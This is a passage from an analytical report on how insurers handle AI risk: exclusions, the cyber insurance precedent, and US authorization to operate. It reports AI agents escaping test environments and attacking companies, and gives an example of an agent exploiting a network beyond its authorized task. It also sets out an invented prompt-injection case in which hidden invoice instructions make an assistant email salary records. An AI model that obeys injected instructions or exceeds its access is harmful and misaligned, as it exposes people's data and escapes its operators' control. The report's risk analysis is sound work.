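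Insurers also point to the number of US lawsuits involving generative AI, which grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Gallagher figures reported by Insurance Journal. CSIS traces the figures to Testudo, which sells cover against these lawsuits. The growth started from a small base, and much of it has little to do with security. Patent and copyright claims made up about 23% of the cases, and privacy and related personal claims about 10%. The lawsuits are decent evidence that AI produces claims insurers didn't expect, but weaker evidence about attacks.

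Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI losses because they know little about their own customers. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market and reported that most answers were based on opinion, partly because insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI at all. CSIS makes a weaker argument, that insurers cannot set a premium because the same failure, a system confidently producing false content, has cost anything from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion. But its examples are different kinds of loss, which an insurer would price separately. The smallest was an Air Canada chatbot's mistake, the largest was Anthropic's copyright settlement, and a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup came from criminals using a deepfake of its executives.

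### The Geneva Association's assessment

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, rated generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for insurability. A red rating means that generative AI violates the criterion under traditional insurance models, yellow means that it presents some challenges, and green means that the challenges are minimal.

| Criterion | Main concern about generative AI | Red? |
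|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Without systematic checks, it is hard to tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale | Yes |
| Average loss | Misinformation or fines could make a typical incident expensive | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Records are scarce, though there should be enough losses in the medium term | No |
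| Unequal information | Insurers struggle to verify the risk and how customers manage it | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty pushes up prices, which small firms may not afford | No |
| Cover limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content | No |
| Legal permissibility | Changing laws make it hard to define what is insurable | No |

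CSIS describes this assessment inconsistently, listing loss frequency as the third red criterion in one passage and average loss in another. Average loss is correct, because the association's own summary, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and unequal information. CSIS counts five of the remaining criteria as yellow and one as green.

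Unequal information is the strongest of the three arguments for exclusion. An insurer can cap its loss on any one policy with a limit, although this helps less if many customers claim at once. It can also manage a high average loss if it knows roughly what that average is, as with airliners. But an insurer that can't see which models a customer runs, or whether the customer's safeguards exist, has no sound way to tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance suggests that this matters, because firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in cover. That may be adverse selection, or those firms may have learned from experience.

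The Geneva Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective", and they cover all business risks from generative AI, including copyright and discrimination. Leung and colleagues are more optimistic about some individual risks, and judge that hallucination and model drift meet all six criteria in their shorter list. However, they consider pricing feasible partly because several insurers already quote a price, which shows only that those insurers are willing to sell cover.

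Supporters of exclusion can cite the Geneva Association's assessment of the problem, but the association recommends the opposite response. It urges insurers to model scenarios and pilot products "instead of waiting for perfect data".

### The precedent of silent cyber

Insurers faced a similar problem with computer attacks. In June 2017, malware named NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and destroyed data on their computers. The US drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, the kind companies buy for fires and storms. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, because Western governments had blamed Russia for the attack. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023.

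Silent cyber is a loss from a computer attack that falls under a policy whose writers never considered such attacks. The Merck case showed insurers that an old exclusion written for another purpose might not protect them. Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many specialist insurers operate, responded by demanding explicit wording. Leung and colleagues describe bulletins that required insurers to state by 2020 whether their property business covered or excluded cyber losses.

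In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees the same pattern happening faster with AI. Insurers who favour exclusion can point out that it didn't end cyber insurance. Munich Re estimates that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025 (as reported in Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026).

The comparison makes the insurers look better than it should, though, for two reasons. First, separate cyber policies had existed since the late 1990s, so a company that lost silent cover around 2020 could turn to an established market, whereas a company that loses silent AI cover today has only the small, new market for affirmative products. Second, Lloyd's made insurers choose between covering and excluding, but US insurers face no such general requirement, so their policies can remain silent on AI. Leung and colleagues suggest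 that regulators set disclosure standards modelled on the Lloyd's bulletins.

### What the new exclusions remove

Most US general liability insurers base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three endorsements, which are optional additions that change a policy's terms. The table compares them with a broader form from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

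| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Claims over any use, deployment or development of AI |

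"Personal and advertising injury" covers wrongs such as defamation and some invasions of privacy. An insurer worried mainly about a chatbot defaming somebody can therefore choose CG 40 48 and keep covering physical injuries.

The ISO forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the US independent insurance agents' association (the Big "I"), distinguishes generative AI from ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions. The word "responses" blurs the distinction, because a fraud filter that returns "approve" or "decline" arguably creates a response, although few engineers would call it generative.

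The phrase "arising out of" broadens the exclusions further. US courts often read it as requiring only a loose causal link, so AI need not be the main cause of an injury. Suppose a manager uses a chatbot to draft maintenance instructions, a contractor follows them and leaves a floor hatch open, and a visitor falls through it. The open hatch is the immediate cause, but an insurer with CG 40 47 in its policy could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The visitor's lawyers would reply that courts usually read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will interpret these exclusions.

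Some insurers go further. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the customer's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Under that wording, an insurer can exclude a claim with barely any causal link between the AI use and the loss. Dubose and Van Houten, lawyers who represent policyholders, advise customers to negotiate such terms before signing.

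Berkley's exclusion is broader still, applying to all AI, generative or not, and to its use "by any person or entity". According to Insurance Journal, it also applies to, among other things, a company's failure to spot AI-generated content from somebody else and its breach of any legal duty concerning AI. Read literally, the exclusion could leave directors without cover when shareholders sue over a data theft in which the criminals used AI, even if the company never did. Because the wording includes "alleged", a plaintiff's accusation might be enough to trigger it.

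Sources disagree about when Berkley filed this form. Leung and colleagues say late 2025, and CSIS describes it as a proposal that the *Financial Times* first reported that November. But a Big “I” article, which Leung and colleagues date to October 2025, described the exclusion as already in use. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing this form with an earlier Berkley exclusion for general liability and other lines, which Leung and colleagues also list. Berkley could also have used the form before filing it elsewhere, because Big “I” gives it as an example from surplus lines, a part of the US market where insurers generally don't need state approval for their wording.

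### How far insurers have adopted them

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The technology publication The Information reported on 23 April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that the requests came from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

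Neither number measures how many customers have lost cover. The 80% is a share of requests, and one insurance group can file many requests through its subsidiaries in different states. Approval also allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the *Financial Times*. But according to CSIS, AIG has said that it has no current plans to use the exclusion.

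Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, whose product covers losses that the exclusions remove, made the boldest forecast, that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. Fast adoption is possible because ISO's forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to a law firm that PYMNTS cites. Insurers usually add new endorsements at renewal, so the effect should appear gradually.

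### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find out which AI threats insurers cover or exclude. They checked their list of 55 AI threats against 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements offering AI cover, six existing types of policy such as cyber and directors' liability, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. This gave 1,430 pairings of a threat with an insurance item.

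Three people independently coded each cell from the same set of insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports. They marked a cell as affirmative if public material named the threat or clearly captured it, excluded if the wording ruled it out, silent if coverage would depend on disputed wording, and blank if they found no position. Language models helped to find sources, but only the three people chose the codes. They discussed disagreements and used the more cautious code when they couldn't agree.

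They left 969 cells blank. The other 461 divide as follows:

| Position | Cells | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

If a product page included the claim that a policy "covers AI hallucination", the coders marked it affirmative without seeing the contract, which might contain a low limit, a narrow definition or a condition the customer had failed to meet. Leung and colleagues also have no data on claims paid. Their results therefore don't show that insurers cover about half of AI risk.

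The percentages also depend heavily on which products are in the table. More than half of the 26 items were included because they advertise AI cover, which partly explains a large affirmative share. Each item counts equally, however many customers it has. AIUC supplies 44 affirmative cells. ISO's exclusions, which most US general liability insurers could adopt, supply only three excluded cells because the coders read them narrowly. Two broader items, Berkley's exclusion and a group of exclusions aimed at architects and engineers, account for 72 of the 91 excluded cells.

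The table is more useful for comparing threats. One insurer often covers a threat that another excludes, and Leung and colleagues conclude that exclusion is a choice about which policy should cover a risk, not proof that the risk is uninsurable. This fits the insurers' argument fairly well, provided that customers can buy the other policy.

### One theft, three policies

Take a payroll-software company whose AI assistant reads documents and answers questions about its clients' employees. A criminal sends in an invoice containing hidden instructions, and the assistant emails thousands of salary records to the criminal. The company spends $800,000 on investigators, lawyers and letters to the victims. Its clients demand $2 million, and some of their employees sue over their privacy for another $200,000. (The case and the figures are invented.)

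The company would probably claim first on its cyber policy, which typically pays for investigating a breach and often for lawsuits that follow. The insurer might object that nobody gained unauthorized access, since the criminal never logged in and the assistant used permissions the company had given it. The company would reply that the criminal had no right to the data and only used the assistant to get it. Leung and colleagues expect prompt injection to remain mainly a matter for cyber insurance, because stolen data fits the wording of cyber policies even when a language model is involved.

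The clients' $2 million could also fall under technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers a technology supplier whose product or service fails. This cover is less certain. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, written by a law firm for policyholders, reports that some insurers in this line now decline to cover liability for AI outputs or exclude AI-related errors. An exclusion like Berkley's could remove cover for the whole $2 million. If neither policy has such an exclusion, the cyber and technology insurers may argue about which pays first.

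General liability is the least promising of the three. The employees could argue that the leak violated their privacy, which may count as personal and advertising injury, but either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would let the insurer refuse the claim. Many general liability insurers would have refused it anyway, because ISO has offered a separate exclusion for disclosure of confidential data since 2014. The new forms therefore change little for ordinary data theft and matter more when an attack causes physical harm, for example if hidden instructions make an AI agent shut down a building's ventilation.

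The company could recover nearly all of its $3 million or very little, depending on the policy wording. Fenwick calls this "gap risk", where each policy covers part of an event and the exclusions overlap. The outcome also depends on how the victims' lawyers describe the claim, which the company doesn't control.

### Cyber insurers are mostly staying in

Cyber insurers have mostly not followed the general liability insurers. Claims Journal, which interviewed executives and analysts, reported in August 2026 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies to deal with AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, though nobody reported any damage.

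Most cyber policies are written for losses that begin with a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data. An AI agent can cause a loss without one. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no conventional attacker, and the company authorized the agent's initial access.

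Insurers are mostly clarifying that existing cover applies when AI is involved. QBE says its cyber policy still applies if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and it regards AI as an amplifier of existing risk. This makes sense for an insurer with years of claims from data thefts and ransomware. Those claims give it a starting point for estimating losses, which a general liability insurer lacks, though the estimate may be wrong by some factor.

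Some executives told Claims Journal that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for cases where a single AI model contributes to losses at many organisations, and for cases where an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may treat as a non-cyber event. CSIS describes a less visible restriction, the sublimit, which nominally covers AI losses but only up to a small fraction of the policy's full limit. A customer with a $10 million cyber policy and a $250,000 sublimit for AI would still bear most of a serious AI loss.

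The insurers' statements describe their intentions, but the outcome of any dispute will depend on the contracts. Insurers have gone furthest in excluding AI losses from general liability and directors' insurance. Losses from attacks on AI systems, however, usually fall under cyber insurance, where insurers have so far preferred to keep covering them.

### Does exclusion slow adoption?

The main objection to excluding AI losses is that it leaves businesses uninsured and discourages them from using AI. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Its leading example is from 2012, when the United States and Europe cut off most of Iran's oil exports by denying tankers liability insurance.

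The tanker example is stronger than the case for AI because tankers needed the insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports, while no comparable rule stops an office from using a chatbot. The argument is stronger for suppliers, since business customers often refuse to deal with a supplier that can't prove it has cover. CSIS does not measure a slowdown, and the ISO exclusions have been available for less than a year.

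The objection also combines two harms, slower AI adoption and unexpected uninsured losses, that partly work against each other. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI risks. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through definitions and revised base wording, which are easier to miss than a page headed "exclusion". Firms that miss the change will carry on using AI, so adoption won't slow much, but they will discover only when they claim that they must bear losses they thought were insured.

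Lam replies for the insurers that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Customers would then lose their cover for ordinary accidents too. This is plausible for a company built entirely on AI, but less so for an accountant who uses it to draft letters, because a competing insurer would probably insure the accountant. McMullin expects market pressure to restrain the broadest exclusions for similar reasons, and thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risk instead of refusing it. Insurers can also argue that separate AI cover is fairer, because customers who don't use AI would no longer help pay for those who do.

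The harder problem for insurers is that excluding AI losses leaves them with few claims to learn from. They can watch court cases and competitors' results, but competitors have reasons to keep their claims data private. One general liability insurer can sensibly exclude AI and let others learn first, but if nearly all of them do, they will still lack the data they say they are waiting for.

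## The case that insurance moves liability without improving security

Insurers that sell AI cover and insurers that exclude AI losses disagree about timing, but both assume that an insurer with enough data could price the risk. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, expect insurers to pay for some AI losses but doubt that this will make many AI systems safer.

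*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) responds to proposals to make AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause. A company that faces more lawsuits will buy more liability insurance, and the insurer's prices and conditions will then determine how much the company gains by being careful. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will set premiums by crude measures such as a company's size and sector. Those measures may be enough to keep an insurer solvent, but a company that spends a million dollars on safety would pay the same premium as a similar company that spends nothing.

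Schwarcz and Wolff draw their evidence from the history of cyber insurance. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards stopped attacks, offer discounts to customers who used them, and update their requirements at each yearly renewal. They say that the market grew, but that insurers mostly didn't do these things.

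*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives four reasons why cyber insurers struggled to improve security. They had poor data on losses, couldn't tell well-protected customers from badly protected ones, didn't know which safeguards worked, and feared a catastrophe that would hit many customers at once. The fear of catastrophe matters here mainly because it keeps policies small, and few companies will rebuild their security to please an insurer that would cover only a fraction of a serious loss. Schwarcz and Wolff expect all four problems to recur with AI, often in a worse form, except for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may be common enough to model.

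### How cyber insurers set their prices

Cyber insurers mostly assess applicants by questionnaire. They ask whether the company encrypts its data, installs software updates promptly, and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A company can answer "yes" to the last question even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts, which an attacker could then use to get in.

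The most detailed evidence on pricing comes from documents that US insurers file with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Only some contained a price formula. *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance* (Romanosky, 2022) counts 42 and sorts them into three methods.

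The simplest pricing method is a flat rate. One insurer assumed that 0.20% of its customers would suffer a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800. The expected loss was therefore $99.60 per customer, and after setting aside 35% of the premium for profit, the insurer charged everybody $153. Other insurers began with a base rate that depended on the customer's size and type of business. A third group also multiplied the base rate by factors for things like security infrastructure, governance and past claims.

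Some insurers did charge more for poor security, at least in their filings, but their numbers were often guesses. One insurer wrote that a lack of data had "constrained the traditional actuarial methods", which Romanosky translates as "We don't know." Another copied its main competitors' rates. A third took its loss trend from ten years of claims in fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage pension plans and similar funds.

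These filings end in 2017, before ransomware transformed the market. The price formulas also come only from policies that need state approval, while a sizeable share of cyber cover may be sold in the surplus lines market, where policies don't need it.

Even accurate pricing would give most customers only a weak incentive to improve security. Romanosky and colleagues put average premiums at $10,000 to $25,000 a year. A 25% discount would save a customer at the top of that range $6,250, which might pay for a staff training course but not for a security engineer. An insurer has more influence when it refuses to sell a policy until the customer installs a safeguard, because the customer then stands to lose the whole policy.

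### Why insurers stopped auditing

Cyber insurers used to check customers' security much more thoroughly. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes insurers and brokers around 2000 who sent auditors to test customers' networks and told customers what to rebuild. AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security an outside body had audited and certified. One insurer estimated at the time that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar helping customers avoid losses.

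Selling cyber insurance was very profitable. AIG reportedly had a loss ratio of 11% on its early sales, meaning it paid out 11 cents in claims for each dollar of premium. As late as 2018 the median US cyber insurer had a loss ratio of 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally. These profits attracted competitors, and customers could choose the insurer with the shortest questionnaire and the fewest demands, so an insurer that insisted on an audit was likely to lose the sale. While claims stayed low, insurers also lost little by not knowing much about their customers.

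The AI market could repeat this history. Firms such as AIUC still require an audit before they sell cover, but if AI policies prove as profitable as early cyber policies did, a competitor could offer similar cover after a ten-minute form. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to push for this. AIUC can keep requiring audits as long as its customers want the certificate to show to their own clients, a motive that early buyers of cyber insurance mostly lacked.

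### The ransomware claims of 2019 and 2020

Until about 2018, most cyber claims came from thefts of personal data. The victims were usually large companies, and much of the cost was legal. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study that put the average legal costs of a breach at $1.07 million and the cost of notifying the people affected at $170,000. Then criminals turned to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Ransomware gangs attacked businesses of every size, and much of the loss came from interrupted work, so records of data thefts at large retailers were a poor guide to what a small manufacturer would lose in a week without computers.

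Claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. One insurer told researchers that it had overhauled its ransomware model in response, but that "it was from my understanding and not from real data". The loss ratios of five large insurers, which Woods and Wolff took from US regulators' reports, show how unevenly the losses fell:

| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
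|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| CNA | 27% | 33% | 106% | 88% | 27% |
| Axis | 7% | 19% | 46% | 105% | 86% |
| Hartford | 16% | 32% | 25% | 16% | 16% |

Hartford's ratio never went above 32%. It may have chosen its customers better, charged them more, or sold to businesses that the gangs attacked less.

Supporters of cyber insurance point to the recovery in 2022, after insurers had begun to demand better security. Woods and Wolff think it is too early to credit the insurers, since the war in Ukraine may also have disrupted ransomware gangs. Across the 13 insurers in their data with results for both 2021 and 2022, premiums rose from about $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion, while claims costs (premiums multiplied by loss ratios) rose from about $2.1 billion to $2.2 billion. The combined loss ratio fell because premiums grew,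 not because claims costs fell. If the insurers were charging the same customers more, those customers were no safer on average. If the extra money came from new customers, the average customer did cost less. We can't tell from the totals which of these happened, so the lower loss ratio isn't proof of better security.

### What lawyers keep out of the record

An insurer that pays thousands of claims should be able to work out which safeguards fail, provided it knows how each attacker got in and what protection the victim had. But the lawyers whom insurers appoint often stop anyone from writing that down.

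*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 investigators of computer attacks and 16 people from the insurance industry. After an attack, a customer typically calls the insurer's hotline, and a law firm answers. The law firm recommends an investigator from the insurer's approved list and often hires the investigator itself. In the US, someone suing a company can demand relevant documents, but communications that help a lawyer give legal advice may be exempt, so hiring the investigator through a lawyer improves the chance of keeping the findings secret.

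Many lawyers also prefer not to have a report that others could demand. One said that before a court ruled against Capital One over its breach report, about 75% of cases produced a written report, and that more than 75% now do not. An investigator described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable". One of the largest US cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims.

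Most insurers accept this, and it makes financial sense for each of them. A frank report could raise the cost of a lawsuit that the insurer is paying for now, while the report's benefit comes later and is spread across many customers, some of whom will have moved to a competitor. Four law firms held 38% of the law-firm places on insurers' lists, so a few firms' habits affect much of the market.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) adds that lawyers frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the victim, and sometimes insist on investigators who don't know the victim's network. It shares three authors with *Lessons Lost* and probably many of its interviews, so it offers little independent confirmation. Both papers describe what lawyers do much better than they measure its effect on security. Woods and colleagues were not confident their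 interviewees could isolate that effect, partly because people don't like to blame their own profession. Most of the lawyers thought victims were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, though a sizeable minority disagreed.

The same interviews contain the best evidence that insurers do improve one part of security. A small firm with no plan for an attack gets a phone number to call, an investigator who has handled many similar cases, and fees typically about 30% below the normal rate. This can reduce the damage even if it doesn't prevent the next attack. Woods and colleagues conclude that cyber insurance has probably improved planning for incidents.

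Shauhin Talesh, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, finds in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025) that insurers' risk-management services make customers look responsible without improving their data security much. The book draws on interviews, observation and insurers' documents. Talesh also says that regulators and rating agencies have come to defer to insurers' practices without evidence that those practices work.

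That is a fair criticism of the regulators, but a lack of evidence that a service works doesn't show that it fails. Talesh also documents that security remains weak among US organisations, but insured firms might have been weaker still without insurance. Romanosky raises the possibility that many firms already spend a sensible amount on security from their own point of view, because the median data breach costs a firm only about $200,000. An insurer that doesn't get them to spend more hasn't necessarily made a mistake, although the firm's costs leave out harm to the people whose data leaks.

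### The replies

In 2012, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case for insurers as regulators. They argued that insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting the information needed to set safety standards, and can use that information to reward careful customers. In their view, insurance can make people more careful than they would be without it, despite moral hazard.

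*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) replies directly to Schwarcz and Wolff and applies similar reasoning to AI. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but its owner doesn't benefit from that protection and so invests too little in fire safety. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every improvement. AI companies have a similar problem because a disaster at one would damage them all. Trout, who did the research before joining AIUC, agrees that insurers won't help much without laws that require disclosure and assign liability clearly.

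Trout's main evidence from cyber insurance is that insurers have recently agreed to require a few safeguards, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for signs of an attack). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* goes further and credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. That doesn't fit well with Woods and Wolff's history, in which insurers competed to ask for less during most of that decade and became stricter only after ransomware claims rose. Insurers very likely sped up adoption after that, since companies that need a policy have to comply. But nobody has separated their influence from that of regulators, software suppliers and the attacks themselves.

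Continuous scanning is more promising. Newer firms ask an applicant for its email domain, find the computers it has connected to the internet, and check them from outside for known weaknesses. They repeat the scan during the policy and warn the customer when something dangerous appears. This avoids the main faults of the questionnaire, because the insurer doesn't rely on the customer's answers or wait a year to ask again. One of these firms reported that it cut its ransomware claims by 65% between April and September 2020 by warning customers about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were exploiting.

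A fall of that size is encouraging, particularly because ransomware claims were rising across the industry that year. But the evidence is one firm's account of its own product over six months. The firm may have turned away risky applicants in the same period, and there is no comparison group of similar customers who were not warned.

Selection effects are an even bigger problem when insurers compare customers who have a safeguard with customers who don't. In an invented example, 500 customers employ a security specialist and have a 1% chance of an attack each year, while 500 others have no specialist and a 3% chance. The insurer sends useless warnings, and only the customers with specialists act on them. The insurer would find that customers who acted on warnings had 67% fewer attacks. The same caution applies to another firm's finding that organisations using Google Workspace had the fewest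 incidents, because companies that choose it may differ in many other ways. An insurer could get a much better answer by sending a new type of warning to a random half of the affected customers a few weeks before the rest.

Insurers have also begun to get data directly from cloud companies that shows whether a customer has switched on multi-factor authentication. Yet many insurers with access to such data still require the questionnaire. Woods and Wolff suggest that this is partly because it covers management practices that no scan can detect, and partly because a signed answer is useful in a dispute over a claim. The second use helps the insurer decide who pays but does little for security.

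Trout also argues that premiums can discourage a company from taking on too much risk even if they don't reflect its safeguards, as long as they rise with its size and the scale on which it uses AI. That works only if the insurer measures use. A bank that lets a hundred agents move money may have the same revenue as a bank that lets one agent draft letters, and a premium based on revenue would not discourage the first bank from taking the extra risk.

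In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predict that the market will supply AI insurance, as it has for earlier new liabilities. They cite cyber insurance as a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the US alone, though that figure looks more like a global one, because Munich Re estimated the worldwide market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. Their prediction is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's conclusion, because an insurance market can thrive without making its customers more secure.

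Wolff's tone has softened a little. In *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026), Wolff writes that cyber insurers' recommendations improved as incidents accumulated, and that better disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks insurers can price and manage. Wolff still expects AI risk to be harder for insurers to handle than cyber risk because AI is more complex and changes faster.

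### Which parts of the cyber record apply to AI

The problem with lawyers should apply to AI incidents almost unchanged, at least in the US, because the same law firms and insurers will handle many of them under the same confidentiality rules. An AI agent's logs might show exactly which instruction misled it, but a lawyer who worries about a written report on a vulnerable server will worry just as much about a written analysis of those logs. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers start by requesting reports on small incidents that are unlikely to reach court. AI insurers could include such requests in their policies from the beginning.

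Competition is also likely to gradually weaken AI insurers' checks, for the reasons already given. Insurers face a new difficulty with AI losses, which turn up in cyber, general liability and professional policies, so each team at an insurer sees only some of them. By contrast, most cyber risk now sits in separate cyber policies, so one team sees most of the claims.

The scanning record applies less well to AI systems. An outside scan can find an outdated server, but it can't show how an assistant will respond to a malicious email. Scanning a Copilot customer in early 2025 would not have revealed EchoLeak, and a warning would have helped little because the customer had no setting to change. Multi-factor authentication spread partly because each customer could switch it on. When the weakness is in a supplier's model, the insurer is pressing a policyholder that can't fix it. To influence the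 supplier, the insurer would have to insure it or persuade many customers to switch suppliers.

Security vendors' own guarantees had a similar gap. Woods and Wolff list more than 20 cyber warranties announced between 2014 and 2023, which promise to compensate customers if a security product fails. One from the auditing firm AsTech covered only vulnerabilities known at the time of the audit. A comparable guarantee for an AI assistant would cover known prompt injections but not a future attack like EchoLeak.

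Insurers have more ways to improve security where customers control the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. The 97% would be more informative alongside the figure for companies that had no breach, which might be nearly as high. Still, insurers can require and check limits on what an AI system can access, a familiar safeguard that reduces the damage even when a new attack works.

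AI insurers also have an advantage that cyber insurers lacked, because a tester can attack a copy of an AI system thousands of times at little cost, while few companies would let an insurer do that to their live network. Trout argues that cheap testing makes data on AI risks easier to get than data on nuclear power was when that industry was new. Schwarcz and Wolff reply in effect that most insurers lack the experts to run such tests and that customers will resist them. An insurer can hire the experts, and a customer that wants cover badly enough will agree to the tests, but the results help the insurer set prices only if they predict losses.

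## The case for signing off on the remaining risk, and the case for designing it out

An organisation that cannot buy useful cover for an AI system still has to decide whether to run it, usually through risk sign-off. Managers already sign for ordinary software that contains undiscovered bugs, without claims data or an insurer's price. Supporters of sign-off think managers can do the same for AI, provided they know what they are accepting. Opponents argue that some AI systems carry a risk that nobody can estimate but a designer could remove, and that managers should send those systems back for redesign instead of signing for them.

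### The US authorization to operate

The US government's authorization to operate is a very formal sign-off. Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information systems, and NIST wrote the process that agencies follow. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes that process step by step.

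Suppose a benefits agency wants an assistant that reads letters and emails from the public, looks up claimants' files and sends replies. A supplier hosts the language model. The agency first rates the system low, moderate or high, based on how much damage would follow if outsiders read the files, altered them or made them unavailable. Suppose it chooses moderate because the files contain bank and health details. That rating comes with a starting set of security requirements, called controls, such as giving each account access only to the data it needs. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000 controls, and most military and intelligence systems have to meet several hundred of them.

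After engineers put the controls in place, an assessor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks that the system's settings match its paperwork. Here the assessor finds an old account with too much access, logs that staff delete too early, and an assistant that sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a letter. The agency enters all three in a plan of action and milestones, a list of known weaknesses with a date for each repair. It can fix the account and the logs within a month. It can promise a better filter for the hidden instructions, but it can't say when that weakness will be gone.

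The file then goes to the authorizing official, a senior government manager who can reject the system or approve it with conditions, such as a six-month limit or a ban on connecting the assistant to the payments system.

Signing makes the official answerable for running the system at the stated level of risk, including the risk to claimants. By signing, the official judges that the system is useful enough to run despite the listed weaknesses. The official doesn't promise that no attack will succeed, and wouldn't normally pay for the damage. Contractors can carry out the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk. The approval also covers only one use of the software. If a tax office wants the same assistant, it generally needs its own authorization, because its staff, data and procedures are different.

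Sign-off suits a new technology in some ways. An official can decide without a record of past losses, can insist on a short trial, and, unlike an insurer, doesn't risk losing a sale by being strict. But the claimants, who would suffer most from a leak, have no part in the decision, and signing off sets aside no money for them.

### Slow approvals and shallow checks

Authorizing officials may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. According to Carroll, they more readily approve a file that is complete and looks familiar, whatever the system's actual security. Assessors often lack the right knowledge and routinely ask for documents about physical hardware when the software runs in a cloud. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater", where people complete a checklist and nobody understands the risks.

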